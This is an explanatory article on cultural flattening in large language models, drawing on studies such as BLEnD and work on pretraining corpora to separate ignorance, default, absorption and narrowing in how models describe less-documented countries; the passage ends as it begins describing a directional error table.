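# Cultural flattening in large language models: how less-documented countries come to be described through dominant ones

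## What cultural flattening means

Cultural flattening is the tendency of a large language model to represent a less-documented culture through a dominant or neighbouring one. These models learn from text that covers some countries far more than others. When asked about a country with little written about it, a model may answer with the customs, foods, games or values of a better-documented one. It remains unclear how often this happens and how much of it has a more ordinary explanation, such as a lack of information.

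*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on everyday questions about 16 countries and regions and compared their answers with those of local people. One question asked for the best-known leisure activity among retired men in Azerbaijan, and GPT-4, the strongest model tested, answered chess. No Azerbaijani respondent had given that answer, so the scoring program marked it wrong. The researchers, however, called chess "a viable option" that is more famous in Russia and Türkiye, and grouped it with answers that would suit almost any post-Soviet or Eastern European country.

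*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) later described the episode as a broad post-Soviet stereotype standing in for knowledge of Azerbaijan, which is a stronger claim than the original study supports. When Myung and colleagues asked Azerbaijanis for their country's most popular indoor sport, three respondents said chess and one said basketball. A single answer from GPT-4 isn't enough to show whether it relied on a regional cliché or had a reasonable idea of Azerbaijan that the respondents happened not to apply to pensioners.

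### Where the term comes from

Yu and colleagues use "cultural flattening" for a model's tendency to merge distinct cultures into dominant ones. They derive it from "cultural homogenisation", a social science term for the way dominant cultures standardise others under globalisation and erode their differences, for which they cite a 1996 work by Pieterse. Unlike homogenisation, which changes how people live, flattening is a model's misdescription of people who may not have changed at all.

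The "dominant" culture in the definition can be a neighbouring culture as well as a globally prominent one. Yu and colleagues imagine a question about a popular family game in China. If the model answers Yutnori, a Korean board game, they attribute the error to flattening between China and South Korea, even though South Korea is hardly better documented than China. If it answers Monopoly, they attribute the error to the influence of a culture with abundant text. They also devised a numerical measure of the effect, the cultural flattening score.

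A related idea in research on AI is erasure. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts the scattered vocabulary of the field and separates erasure, where a group becomes statistically invisible in what models write, from stereotyping, where the group does appear but only in a few fixed associations. Dhingra counts both as representational harms, meaning harms that lie in how a system portrays people, and traces erasure largely to prompts that leave identity open, which models fill with the majority group. Qadri and colleagues have applied the notion of erasure to whole cultures. Neither word quite covers the Azerbaijani case, where the country is present by name and the suspicion is that its contents came from elsewhere. (Dhingra also uses "homogenisation", for the sameness of stories and essays that models write, which is a different complaint.)

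### Four different failures

Studies of cultural bias often count several kinds of error together, including four that matter here: ignorance, default, absorption and narrowing. These four probably have different causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The following examples are invented, and all involve Mongolia and its lunar new year, Tsagaan Sar.

A model can fail in two ways when someone asks how Mongolian families celebrate the lunar new year. The failure is ignorance if the reply is "I don't know" or includes a made-up dish that nobody eats. It is absorption if the reply describes another country's customs as Mongolian, such as the red envelopes of money and lion dances of the Chinese new year.

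Suppose a user asks for a short story about a family at new year without naming a country, and the model writes that the family watches the ball drop in Times Square. The model has defaulted to the United States. A Mongolian reader may reasonably feel left out, but the story doesn't misdescribe Mongolia.

Narrowing is another form of flattening, in which a model reduces a country to a few familiar details. For example, questions about Mongolia's new year, its office lunches and what teenagers in Ulaanbaatar do after school all produce answers about horses and fermented mare's milk. Both are Mongolian, and either might be a good answer to some questions, but they leave out most of life in the country.

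Adding a country's name to the question distinguishes default from absorption. If Times Square disappears from the answer when the question mentions Mongolia, the model had assumed a default setting. If Times Square remains, the model is attributing another country's traits to Mongolia, which is absorption.

Ignorance and absorption are harder to separate without asking many questions, since both produce wrong answers. A model that is only guessing should produce refusals, inventions and items from many different countries. Under absorption, the errors should come mostly from one source, and this concentration should be stronger for Mongolia than for countries elsewhere. If wrong answers about Mongolia, Ghana and Peru all lean towards the United States, the model is probably falling back on a default country when it lacks information, whatever country the question names. If errors about Mongolia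 lean towards China and those about Peru do not, the pattern is more specific than a general default. Asking about China also helps. If Mongolian customs appear in descriptions of China just as often as the reverse, the model is mixing up the two countries, and neither has absorbed the other.

To test for narrowing, researchers can ask Mongolians whether the item is part of their culture, which it is, and then count how often it recurs in answers to unrelated questions.

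A fifth possibility, which is not a failure, is that a model describes two countries the same way because they share a custom. Myung and colleagues compared the answers that people in different places gave to the same questions and found the most overlap between Indonesia and West Java (a province of Indonesia), the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. A model that gives the same answer for Spain and Mexico may therefore be right about both. An answer counts as absorption only if people in the named country do not recognise it as their own.

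These checks can't show why a model describes red envelopes when asked about Tsagaan Sar. It might have learned nothing about the holiday and substitute the most similar one, or it might have learned the right information but have a stronger association with the Chinese holiday. Both cases produce the same output, so some researchers look at what happens inside the model.

### How a model arrives at an answer

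A language model works by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It acquires this ability mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token in a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Most of a model's information about Mongolia comes from this stage, so it matters a good deal how much of the text is about each country.

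A later stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example questions with suitable answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. The examples mostly shape the manner of the replies, but they can carry their own cultural assumptions, for instance if their writers all had the same country in mind.

When the finished model receives a question, it first turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of processing steps called layers. The list that a layer holds for a given token is a hidden state, and Yu and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

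*x*(*l*) = *x*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

Here *x*(*l*) is the token's hidden state after layer *l*. The term *a*(*l*) comes from the layer's attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, such as the word "Mongolia" a few places back. *m*(*l*) comes from a small neural network (an MLP) that transforms the token's own hidden state. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, information about Mongolia can be present in the middle layers and still be outweighed by what later layers add.

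In the last step, the model uses the final layer's hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more probable the token. The model selects one token, often the one with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the answer is wrong, a reader can't tell from the text whether the token that begins a correct Mongolian answer was a close second or very unlikely. Yu and colleagues argue for studying hidden states because tests of answers can establish that a model is biased, but not how its internal numbers produce the bias.

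### The BLEnD questions

Much of the research on flattening, including that of Yu and colleagues, draws on BLEnD, a set of questions assembled by Myung and colleagues. They wrote new questions because everyday habits, such as what people usually keep in a back yard, seldom appear in sources like Wikipedia.

To build BLEnD, native speakers from each country or region wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six areas: food, sports, family, education, work life, and a category for holidays, celebrations and leisure. The team removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one place, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then replaced "your country" with the name of each of the 16 countries or regions and had native speakers translate the results, which produced questions in 13 languages. Because every population answers the same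 questions, BLEnD is useful for studying confusion between countries.

The team collected answers to each question from five people, who could each give up to three short answers and were not allowed to use search engines or AI. Respondents had to come from the place in question and have lived there for more than half their lives, though the team could not fully meet this condition for North Korea. Agreement among respondents was limited, with the most popular answer to a question getting an average of 3.16 votes out of five.

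BLEnD has two formats. In the short-answer format, with 15,000 questions, a program reduces words to their base forms and counts a reply as correct if it contains an answer that any respondent gave. A country's score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. This scoring is lenient because one respondent in five is enough, but it can also be harsh because the program can miss a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. The multiple-choice format, with about 37,600 questions in English, offers the most popular local answer and three wrong ones. The wrong options are normally other countries' answers to the same question, at most one per country, and GPT-4 supplied others where there were too few. A wrong choice can therefore usually be linked to a particular country without someone having to work out where it came from, as they would with a wrong short answer.

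Myung and colleagues did work it out for a sample. For each country, people judged 120 GPT-4 replies that the program had marked wrong and noted what was the matter with them. One reply could fall under several headings. The figures for six places, as percentages of those replies, are:

| Country or region | Refusal | Nonsensical | Stereotypical | Another country's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 17.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
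| North Korea | 16.7 | 6.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Spain | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Ethiopia | 8.3 | 24.2 | 48.3 | 4.2 |
| West Java | 3.3 | 38.3 | 21.7 | 1.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Refusals and nonsense correspond roughly to ignorance, stereotypical replies to narrowing, and replies that give another country's view to absorption. Default cannot appear, because every question names a place. By this count, absorption occurs but is a minority problem even where it is worst. The problem for Ethiopia is mostly narrowing. GPT-4 answered most questions about food with injera, the country's well-known flatbread. The West Java results fit the flattening thesis less well. The researchers had expected answers that fit Indonesia at large, but GPT-4 kept offering specialities of West Java itself, such as the dish seblak, whether or not they suited the question.

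Azerbaijan and North Korea, at the top of the last column, each have a better-documented neighbour with the same or a closely related language. GPT-4 sometimes answered Azerbaijani questions in Turkish, and often phrased North Korean answers in words that only South Koreans use. Spain comes third, which thin documentation alone would not easily explain, but it also shares its language with other countries. Three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a shared language may matter as much as a shortage of text.

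The judges also found that many of the replies the automatic check had rejected were acceptable. They gave one point to a reply that applied to the general population and half a point to one that applied under some conditions. On this scale, the rejected replies scored 42.5 out of 100 for Azerbaijan and 82.5 for the United Kingdom. The chess answer also failed the check, and a local person might well accept it.

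These figures describe a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues have since extended the questions to 33 language-culture pairs and run an open competition on them (*SemEval-2026 Task 7*, 2026). They warn that newer models may have been trained on the original questions, which have been public since 2024, and point to some entrants' perfect scores on the original Chinese questions. A recent model's high score on the 2024 questions is therefore weak evidence of cultural knowledge, and Ousidhoum and colleagues base their main results on the new questions.

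### Grading countries by language

To test whether less-documented countries fare worse, most researchers measure documentation with a 2020 ranking from linguistics by Joshi and colleagues, which sorts the world's languages by how much digital material exists in them. Of the languages in BLEnD, Assamese, Azerbaijani and Sundanese are in class 1, Amharic and Hausa in class 2, Greek and Indonesian in class 3, Korean and Persian in class 4, and Arabic, Mandarin, English and Spanish in class 5, the highest. Yu and colleagues reduce the scale to three levels and assign countries to them.

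The ranking broadly works. The models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79.2% on short-answer questions about the United States in English and 12.2% on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. But the ranking has serious faults as a measure of how well a *country* is documented.

Several countries can share one language, so a ranking of languages gives them the same grade even when a model's scores for them differ. In Korean, GPT-4 scored 81% on questions about South Korea and 49% on questions about North Korea. In Tamil, GPT-4.1, a later model that the organisers of the 2026 competition ran for comparison, scored 65% on Singapore and 39% on Sri Lanka.

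Scores in a local language also reflect both knowledge of the country and command of the language. GPT-4 answered 26% of the Ethiopian questions correctly in Amharic and 46% in English, so a large part of the apparent gap in knowledge was trouble with Amharic. Scores also don't always rise with a language's resource class. The same model scored 62% on Azerbaijan in Azerbaijani, a class 1 language, far higher than its score in Amharic, a class 2 language. A study that finds that flattening varies with "resource level" has found a pattern across languages, and further evidence is needed to draw conclusions about countries.

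### Countries are not cultures

The discussion so far treats Azerbaijan or Ethiopia as a single cultural unit, an approach anthropologists have long objected to. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 cultural benchmarks (standard test sets for models) and described six recurring faults. They say BLEnD has three of these faults, because it draws on a skewed pool of participants, uses nationality as a proxy for culture, and treats a handful of people as representative of everybody else. They argue that borders are political constructions shaped by colonisation and migration, and that customs vary within them by class, generation, religion and region. People also disagree about their customs, and the disagreement is part of the culture. A test that keeps only one "Ethiopian answer" therefore does some flattening itself, whichever model is tested.

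BLEnD's respondents for Ethiopia were five men, four of them with a master's degree, and its respondents for Assam, in India, were five women. The five Azerbaijanis whose answers ruled out chess as a pastime of retired men were all under thirty. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that so few people may not represent a country. They also noticed that GPT-4's answers about North Korea leaned towards life in the capital, Pyongyang. Comparisons between countries are not designed to detect this kind of flattening within a country.

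In response to AlKhamissi and colleagues, Ousidhoum and colleagues concede that they use "culture" more narrowly than an anthropologist would, and they defend using national borders on grounds of feasibility. Feasibility explains the choice but does not fully justify it. A better defence is that confusion between two countries can be detected even if neither is uniform, as long as their populations tend to answer differently and the model's answers about one drift towards the other. Asked for the least favourite vegetable in Algeria, GPT-4 named bamiya, the Middle Eastern word for okra. Algerians call okra mloukhiya, and it is not a common food nationwide. Even allowing for differences among Algerians, GPT-4's answer reflects usage further east.

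Among the critics, AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can still be useful as one layer of analysis among several. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, treat culture as "learned, shared, and contested patterns of meaning and practice". They doubt that national labels are enough to describe anyone, but accept that regularities across a population can be informative.

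The strength of the defence depends on how good the evidence is that local people reject the answer. An answer's absence from a list written by five people is weak evidence, because the answer may be common in an age group or province that none of them belonged to. A study that counts every unlisted answer as foreign will therefore tend to overestimate absorption. Asking local people directly whether an answer fits, as Myung and colleagues did for their sample, is slower but much more convincing.

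## How unevenly web and book text covers the world's countries

The usual explanation for flattening is that pretraining data contains very little about some countries. Much of that data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new sample of the web about once a month, free to use. Its October 2026 sample holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers filter these samples and add other sources before training, so figures for the raw crawl describe the available text rather than any particular model's training data.

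Such figures mean different things depending on whether they count text in a country's language, text from the country or text about it. A Manila newspaper that publishes in English adds to the text from and about the Philippines, but not to the text in Tagalog. Flattening should depend mostly on how much text is about a country, which is the hardest of the three to count.

### Text in a country's language

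English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Turkish had 1.35%, Persian 0.70%, and Arabic, an official language of more than twenty countries, 0.65%. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, gives far lower shares for Kyrgyz (0.013%), Tagalog (0.010%) and Khmer, the language of Cambodia (0.009%). A crawl of October's size with those proportions would contain about 880 million pages in English and fewer than 200,000 in Khmer.

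*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets slightly older page shares beside each language's share of the world's speakers:

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

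German's share of the text is more than three times its share of speakers, while Arabic's is about a sixth of its share of speakers. But a model needs enough text about a country, and that amount doesn't have to be proportional to the population. Chinese looks badly under-represented in the table, yet 5.6% of the October crawl would be about 120 million pages.

These percentages are approximate, despite their decimal places. According to Common Crawl, the program that labels the pages can recognise 160 languages, so pages in any other language are uncounted or mislabelled. *M-GATE* suggests that the program also misses a good deal of Arabic because of the dialects and the script. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% for August 2026. Neither method counts words. Still, no plausible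 correction would close a gap of several thousand to one between English and Khmer.

Where text is scarce, it also tends to come from few sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, a cleaned multilingual corpus, along with 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 6.8% of the Khmer. A model trained on those pages presumably learns more about official visits than about family life. In Common Crawl's separate news collection, *Infini-News* (2026) found four to six orders of magnitude less news in some small languages than in the largest ones, and no articles at all in some months.

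Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English. Since October 2024 it has been collecting web addresses in other languages from volunteers. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed and the crawler had over 4,700 new starting points, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025).

### Text from a country and text about it

Web addresses give a rough idea of where text comes from. In early 2026, 29.7% of pages had an address ending in a European country code such as .de, according to Common Crawl. Asian codes accounted for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. The Czech code alone accounted for 1.1%, nearly twice as much as all of Africa. However, 45% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net and could come from anywhere. Most American sites use these endings, so North America appears to supply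 only 1.6%. Many African businesses and newspapers use .com too, so the true African share is probably higher than 0.6%, but the addresses don't show how much higher.

To find out which countries the text is *about*, someone has to read it, or have a model read it. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, did this for a sample of CulturaX, a cleaned web corpus in many languages. They had Command A, a language model made by the company Cohere, tag each text for cultural content and for the country concerned. The table gives the countries that came up most often in six languages, as percentages of the cultural texts with a location tag:

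| Language | Most frequent countries (%) |
|---|---|
| English | United States 18.1, India 8.3, United Kingdom 4.5 |
| Spanish | Spain 31.5, Mexico 13.5, Argentina 12.5 |
| Arabic | Egypt 18.7, Saudi Arabia 10.8, Morocco 5.7 |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74.1, Portugal 10.7, United States 1.3 |
| German | Germany 63.3, Austria 8.8, Switzerland 5.8 |
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73.4, Turkey 2.9, Eritrea 2.4 |

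A ranking of languages doesn't show how unevenly text is divided among countries that share a language. Spain accounts for more than twice as much Spanish text as Mexico, though Mexico has well over twice as many people. Algeria is not among the top five countries for Arabic text.

Sahu and colleagues also ranked countries across all languages together, and India came first. Only one African and one South American country were in the top fifty. This ranking should be read with caution because the team took up to 10,000 documents from every language except English, from which it took 100,000. India has many languages and so contributed many batches, while most of Latin America shared a single Spanish batch. The percentages within each language aren't affected by these differences in sample size.

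Reference works also have gaps. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) started with a list of places from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, which had 11,436 places in Western countries and 1,061 in Arab ones. When they turned to OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, the Arab total rose to 23,765. People had recorded the missing towns' names, but not in the database that researchers and developers usually consult first.

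The open book collections are a poor source of information about present-day customs. Dolma, a training corpus, takes its books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old and mostly English texts, and they make up well under 1% of the corpus. Harvard's *Institutional Books* collection, released in 2025, is much larger, at 983,004 volumes, and covers many more languages. But it reflects what one American university acquired, and its public-domain volumes are largely about a century old or older. Neither collection probably contains much about, for example, how Azerbaijani pensioners spend their afternoons. Commercial developers have also trained on newer books, but they don't publish catalogues that would let anyone count the books by country.

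### How scarcity could lead to absorption

A model trained on little text about Mongolia might describe Chinese customs as Mongolian instead of refusing to answer or guessing at random. The shortage of text only partly explains this. The model also stores what it learns about all countries in the same parameters, so passages about the lunar new year in China, Vietnam and Korea shape what it generates about the lunar new year anywhere. A large number of passages about Mongolia can override this general pattern. If there are only five, the general pattern may be the strongest influence on the output, and it will closely resemble the few well-documented countries that most text about the region covers.

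A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a learner estimates how strongly a custom goes with Mongolia by averaging local and regional evidence:

estimate = (*n* × local rate + *m* × regional rate) / (*n* + *m*)

*n* is the number of Mongolian passages, and *m* is the weight of the regional evidence, expressed as a number of passages. Suppose *m* is 50, and 80% of passages about the Mongolian new year mention buuz, a kind of dumpling, compared with 10% of passages about the region. With five Mongolian passages, the estimate for buuz is (5 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1) / 55, or 0.16. With five hundred, it is 0.74.

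So far this is only ignorance, since the learner has underrated something true. Absorption appears when a foreign custom goes through the same formula. Suppose red envelopes of money occur in 60% of the regional passages and in none of the Mongolian ones:

| Mongolian passages | Buuz | Red envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

With five passages, the learner confidently prefers the wrong custom. The two estimates are level at about 31 passages.

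All of these numbers are invented, and the formula only illustrates the reasoning. Nobody has shown that a language model computes anything like it. The idea is attractive because relying on the region is often sensible, since five passages are a small sample and neighbouring countries do share customs. A learner that used the formula would guess correctly that Mongolians visit their older relatives at new year, even if no Mongolian passage mentioned it. If models do something similar, absorption is a side effect of a method that usually improves their guesses.

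The idea can also be tested. It predicts that borrowed customs will become rarer as text about a country increases, and that they will come from well-documented countries, mostly nearby ones rather than a global default such as the United States. Many papers assume the link between data and flattening. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026), for instance, attributes the homogenising of Indian worldviews to imbalances in training data and user feedback, but doesn't test this.

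### Tracing answers back to the training text

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested part of it in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They used OLMo-7B, a small model whose training text, Dolma, is public and searchable. They gave it openings such as "My neighbor is Mongolian. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 nationalities. A similar opening was about what the neighbour was wearing. Another model then picked out the foods and garments.

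For each item, the team searched Dolma for documents that tied it to a nationality. A document tied the kimono to Japan if both words occurred within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most that OLMo can process at once, and Japan made up at least half of the document's mentions of countries. A somewhat lower share was enough when the words were within two sentences of each other. Japan's score was the number of these documents divided by the number that mention kimonos. The team calculated the same score for every other nationality for which OLMo had produced a kimono. They called the item memorised for a nationality if that nationality's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If OLMo had produced an item for five nationalities or fewer, they called it memorised for the one with the highest score, provided that score passed a minimum.

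The rest of the items were generic, borrowed from another nationality, or vaguer versions of something memorised. The average shares of OLMo's answers were:

| Type of item | Example | Food (%) | Clothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for the nationality in question | Miso soup for Japan | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Memorised for a different nationality | Kimono for South Korea | 11 | 4 |
| Generic, produced for at least half of all nationalities | Rice, jeans | 79.2 | 91.1 |
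| Vaguer version of a memorised item | Robe, from kimono | 4.9 | 3.1 |

OLMo mostly gave generic answers. Nearly four-fifths of its food answers were things like chicken and rice, which fit almost any country. Almost every generic garment appeared at least a thousand times more often in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, than the memorised ones, so frequency alone may explain this. Countries differed widely, though, with memorised dishes making up 42% of the answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad and Tobago.

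The borrowed items follow the direction that the scarcity account predicts. The more documents Dolma had about a country's food, the more often Li and colleagues found its dishes in answers about other countries. The rank correlation was 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Countries with fewer documents about their food had more borrowed dishes in their own answers (a correlation of −0.52), though the team reports this pattern only for food. A model that merely confused countries with one another would not produce this asymmetry.

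But an item this study counts as "borrowed" can still be accurate. The method assigns biryani to India, so biryani counts as borrowed when OLMo describes a Pakistani or a Bangladeshi eating it, though both may well eat it. It assigns the hijab to Iran, so the hijab counts as foreign in Saudi Arabia. Symbols assigned to Iran turned up in 6.2% of the Saudi answers. The 11% for food therefore mixes absorption and shared customs in unknown proportions. Li and colleagues asked people born in eight of the countries whether memorised items were emblematic of their culture, but didn't ask them whether borrowed items were out of place.

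The borrowed items do not always come from neighboring countries. OLMo described South Koreans as wearing kimonos, but also Italians, Kenyans and Salvadorans. American symbols appeared in answers about Zambia, Nicaragua and Macau, although never in more than 1% of them. Li and colleagues suspected that OLMo transfers items between countries that appear together in documents on the same subject, so they examined the documents' topics. For Japan and South Korea, the topics included Asian culture, fashion and weddings, which are plausibly related to kimonos. For Japan and El Salvador, they included martial arts and Dell laptops. In El Salvador's case, OLMo seems more likely to be defaulting to a famous garment for lack of better information than filling a gap with regional evidence.

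Li and colleagues also suggest a mechanism other than the weighted average. Citing experiments by Chang and others, they argue that a model forgets a fact during training unless the fact reappears soon enough. In their account, rare local items drop out and common ones replace them. Both explanations predict much the same answers, so the correlations can't show which is right. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with extra text about a country, and see whether the foreign items disappear. Li and colleagues repeated two of their correlations on a newer version of OLMo, with similar results, but both versions are small models from 2024 that only continue text.

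### Errors that more text would not fix

If scarcity were the whole story, a model should do better on a name the more often it has seen it. Naous and Xu found that this holds only up to a point. They collected 58,086 names of Arab and Western foods, places, people, sports clubs and so on, in both Arabic and English, and placed them in matching texts in the two languages. The models then had to pick the name out of the text. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored as follows on places and women's names:

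| Names and language of the text | Arab (%) | Western (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places, in Arabic | 80.7 | 95.6 |
| Places, in English | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names, in Arabic | 63.4 | 77.4 |
| Women's names, in English | 99.9 | 99.1 |

In Arabic, the model did worse on Arab names than on Western ones, even though one would expect Arab names to appear in its Arabic training text. It also did about ten points worse on Arab sports clubs than on Western ones. The remaining categories showed almost no gap, and for drinks and authors the model did slightly better on the Arab names.

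Naous and Xu counted how often names occur in mC4, a large web corpus. The models they tested did worst on names that occurred fewer than ten times, as expected if the problem were too little data, but also on names that occurred more than a million times. Many of the very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the rice dish makloube also means "flipped", and one place name also means "proposed". Models of about 70 billion parameters recognised such ambiguous place names barely 70% of the time, while most models recognised unambiguous ones nearly 90% of the time. Western names seldom have this problem, because in Arabic they are transcriptions of foreign sounds.

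Models can also confuse Arab names with words in Persian and Urdu, which use the Arabic script. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for example, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". The more often a name occurred in such languages, the worse the models did on it. They also did worse on names they handle as a single token than on names they split into pieces. So for some Arab names, more text of the same kind would probably not help, and part of what looks like a preference for the West comes from spelling and the models' token vocabulary.

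This doesn't count strongly against the scarcity account of flattening, because finding a dish in a sentence takes much less cultural knowledge than saying who eats it. A second test comes closer to measuring that knowledge. Naous and Xu gave models sentences with a gap that only an Arab item could sensibly fill, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to Arab and Western candidates. Even in English, where the models did better, they rated the Western candidate as more likely in roughly 15 to 30% of comparisons for people's names and places. With food and drink, they did poorly in both Arabic and English. Ambiguous Arabic words can't be the main explanation for the English results. But the test offers only Western alternatives, so it can't show whether models would choose an Egyptian dish where a Tunisian one belongs.

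### What the later training stages contain

Models also learn from the examples used after pretraining. The CulturaX figures above come from a larger project by Sahu and colleagues, who tagged 5.6 million samples from ten datasets and released them as CultureMarkers. They found some cultural content in 65.0% of the pretraining texts. The share was 12.1% in Dolci Instruct, a dataset for supervised fine-tuning, and 0.8% in OpenThoughts, which trains models to reason through problems. They call this decline the culture funnel.

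The share of cultural content does not fall at every stage of the funnel. Developers use a dataset called UltraFeedback in a later stage to teach models which answers people prefer, and 17.9% of its prompts had cultural content, more than in Dolci. Subject matter accounts for much of the difference. Mathematics, which has little cultural content, makes up about two-fifths of Dolci and nearly nine-tenths of OpenThoughts. In the Aya Dataset, which volunteers around the world wrote by hand and developers also use for fine-tuning, the share was 68.0%, so the decline results from what developers choose to include rather than from fine-tuning itself.

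The culture tags are fairly noisy. When three people tagged the same texts, their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In most languages, they agreed much more about locations. For the fine-tuning data, the team tagged only the prompts, so the figures show where a model could learn something cultural but don't measure the quality of the answers.

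A low share of cultural examples also doesn't prove that a model loses what it knew. Sahu and colleagues say that they don't know how much pretraining knowledge survives the later stages. (Fine-tuning can also shift which country a model picks when the user names none, which is a separate effect.) What they did test was whether the tags could help. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model, on 3.1 million examples in 67 languages, once as they were and once with the tags attached to the prompts and answers. They removed many of the tags at random so that the model would learn to do without them. These were the results, in per cent:

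| Test | Without tags | Change with tags |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (is this behaviour acceptable in this country?) | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about social groups) | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts about countries) | 30.0 | −1.0 |

Cohere Labs' summary of *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports the three gains but omits the one-point drop on BLEnD. For flattening, the drop matters more than the gains, because BLEnD tests knowledge of what people in a particular country eat and do. The drop may be noise, but the score certainly didn't improve. This is not very surprising, since the examples were translations of 50,000 English prompts. The NormAd result suggests that tags help a model find and use what it already has, but they can't supply facts about Ethiopian breakfasts that were never in the data.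 The team also fine-tuned a finished version of Tiny Aya on only the cultural examples, which raised NormAd by 0.2 points but lowered BLEnD by 0.8 and mathematics by 5.0.

### Knowing a country without its language

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) complicates the use of language shares as a measure of knowledge. The paper tests models with multiple-choice questions about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries, translated into seven languages for a total of 49,280 questions. The models did better in Western languages than in Hindi, Japanese or Chinese. GPT-4 placed 97% of the national parks correctly in English and 60% in Chinese. Mixtral, an open model, got 93% of the monument questions right in English and 20% in Hindi, which is worse than guessing.

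When Tanwar and colleagues sorted the same answers by country, the Western advantage disappeared. Models often scored higher on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain, even though they performed much better in German and Spanish than in the three Asian languages. GPT-4 scored nearly 80% on China and India, about the same as on the United States.

The most likely reason is that much of the text about Asian countries is in English. India came second only to the United States in the English texts that Sahu and colleagues tagged. If so, the scarcity account still holds, as long as it refers to text about a country in any language. But grading a country by its language would not work, since that would put Germany and Spain level with China and ahead of India.

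The nine countries are all large and well documented, and none is in Africa or South America, so the result doesn't show how models handle countries like Mongolia or Trinidad. The facts tested also differ from country to country, and some of the gap may come from easier questions. For example, the birth year of a famous Indian prime minister is easier to recall than that of an obscure German chancellor. The wrong options for a monument or park are always other regions of the same country, so these questions can't detect whether a model has confused two countries.

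## Tests that name a country and look at whose answer comes back

A low score for a country shows that a model often answers questions about it wrongly. Absorption is a narrower claim about which wrong answers the model gives. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about Nigeria, models on average correctly answered about half of the English-language questions about the United States and the United Kingdom, but only about a fifth of those about Nigeria. Because Britain once ruled Nigeria, absorption should produce a surplus of British answers among the errors. But the scores would be the same if the errors were American answers, inventions or refusals.

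Changes in the gap are also hard to interpret. In Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's main languages, the Nigerian deficit shrank from 30 points to 16, even though the models' score on Nigeria fell to 11.2%. The gap narrowed because their scores on the other two countries, which started higher, dropped more, by 22 to 24 points.

Sorting errors by type helps only if the types record which country the wrong answer belongs to. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test with questions from native sources, sorts about 43,600 wrong responses into six types. The largest, at 47.3%, is misidentifying a cultural practice, belief or symbol. This type would include mistaking a Mongolian ritual for a Chinese one as well as mistaking it for another Mongolian ritual.

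*BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a version of BLEnD with pictures, compares answers to the same question in text and in images. Models gave the same wrong answer both times in 8.13% of cases for North Korea and 6.87% for Assam, but only 2.00% for the United States. The paper interprets this as models converging on the answer of a better-documented culture. The repetition suggests that the errors aren't random, but a stereotype about North Korea or a misunderstanding of the question would also recur in both formats.

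### A directional error table

When people in several countries have answered the same questions, as in BLEnD, it is fairly easy to record which country's answer a model gave. For each question, a researcher compares the model's reply with the answers from every country and counts the matches in a table, with a row for the country in the question and a column for the country whose answer matched.

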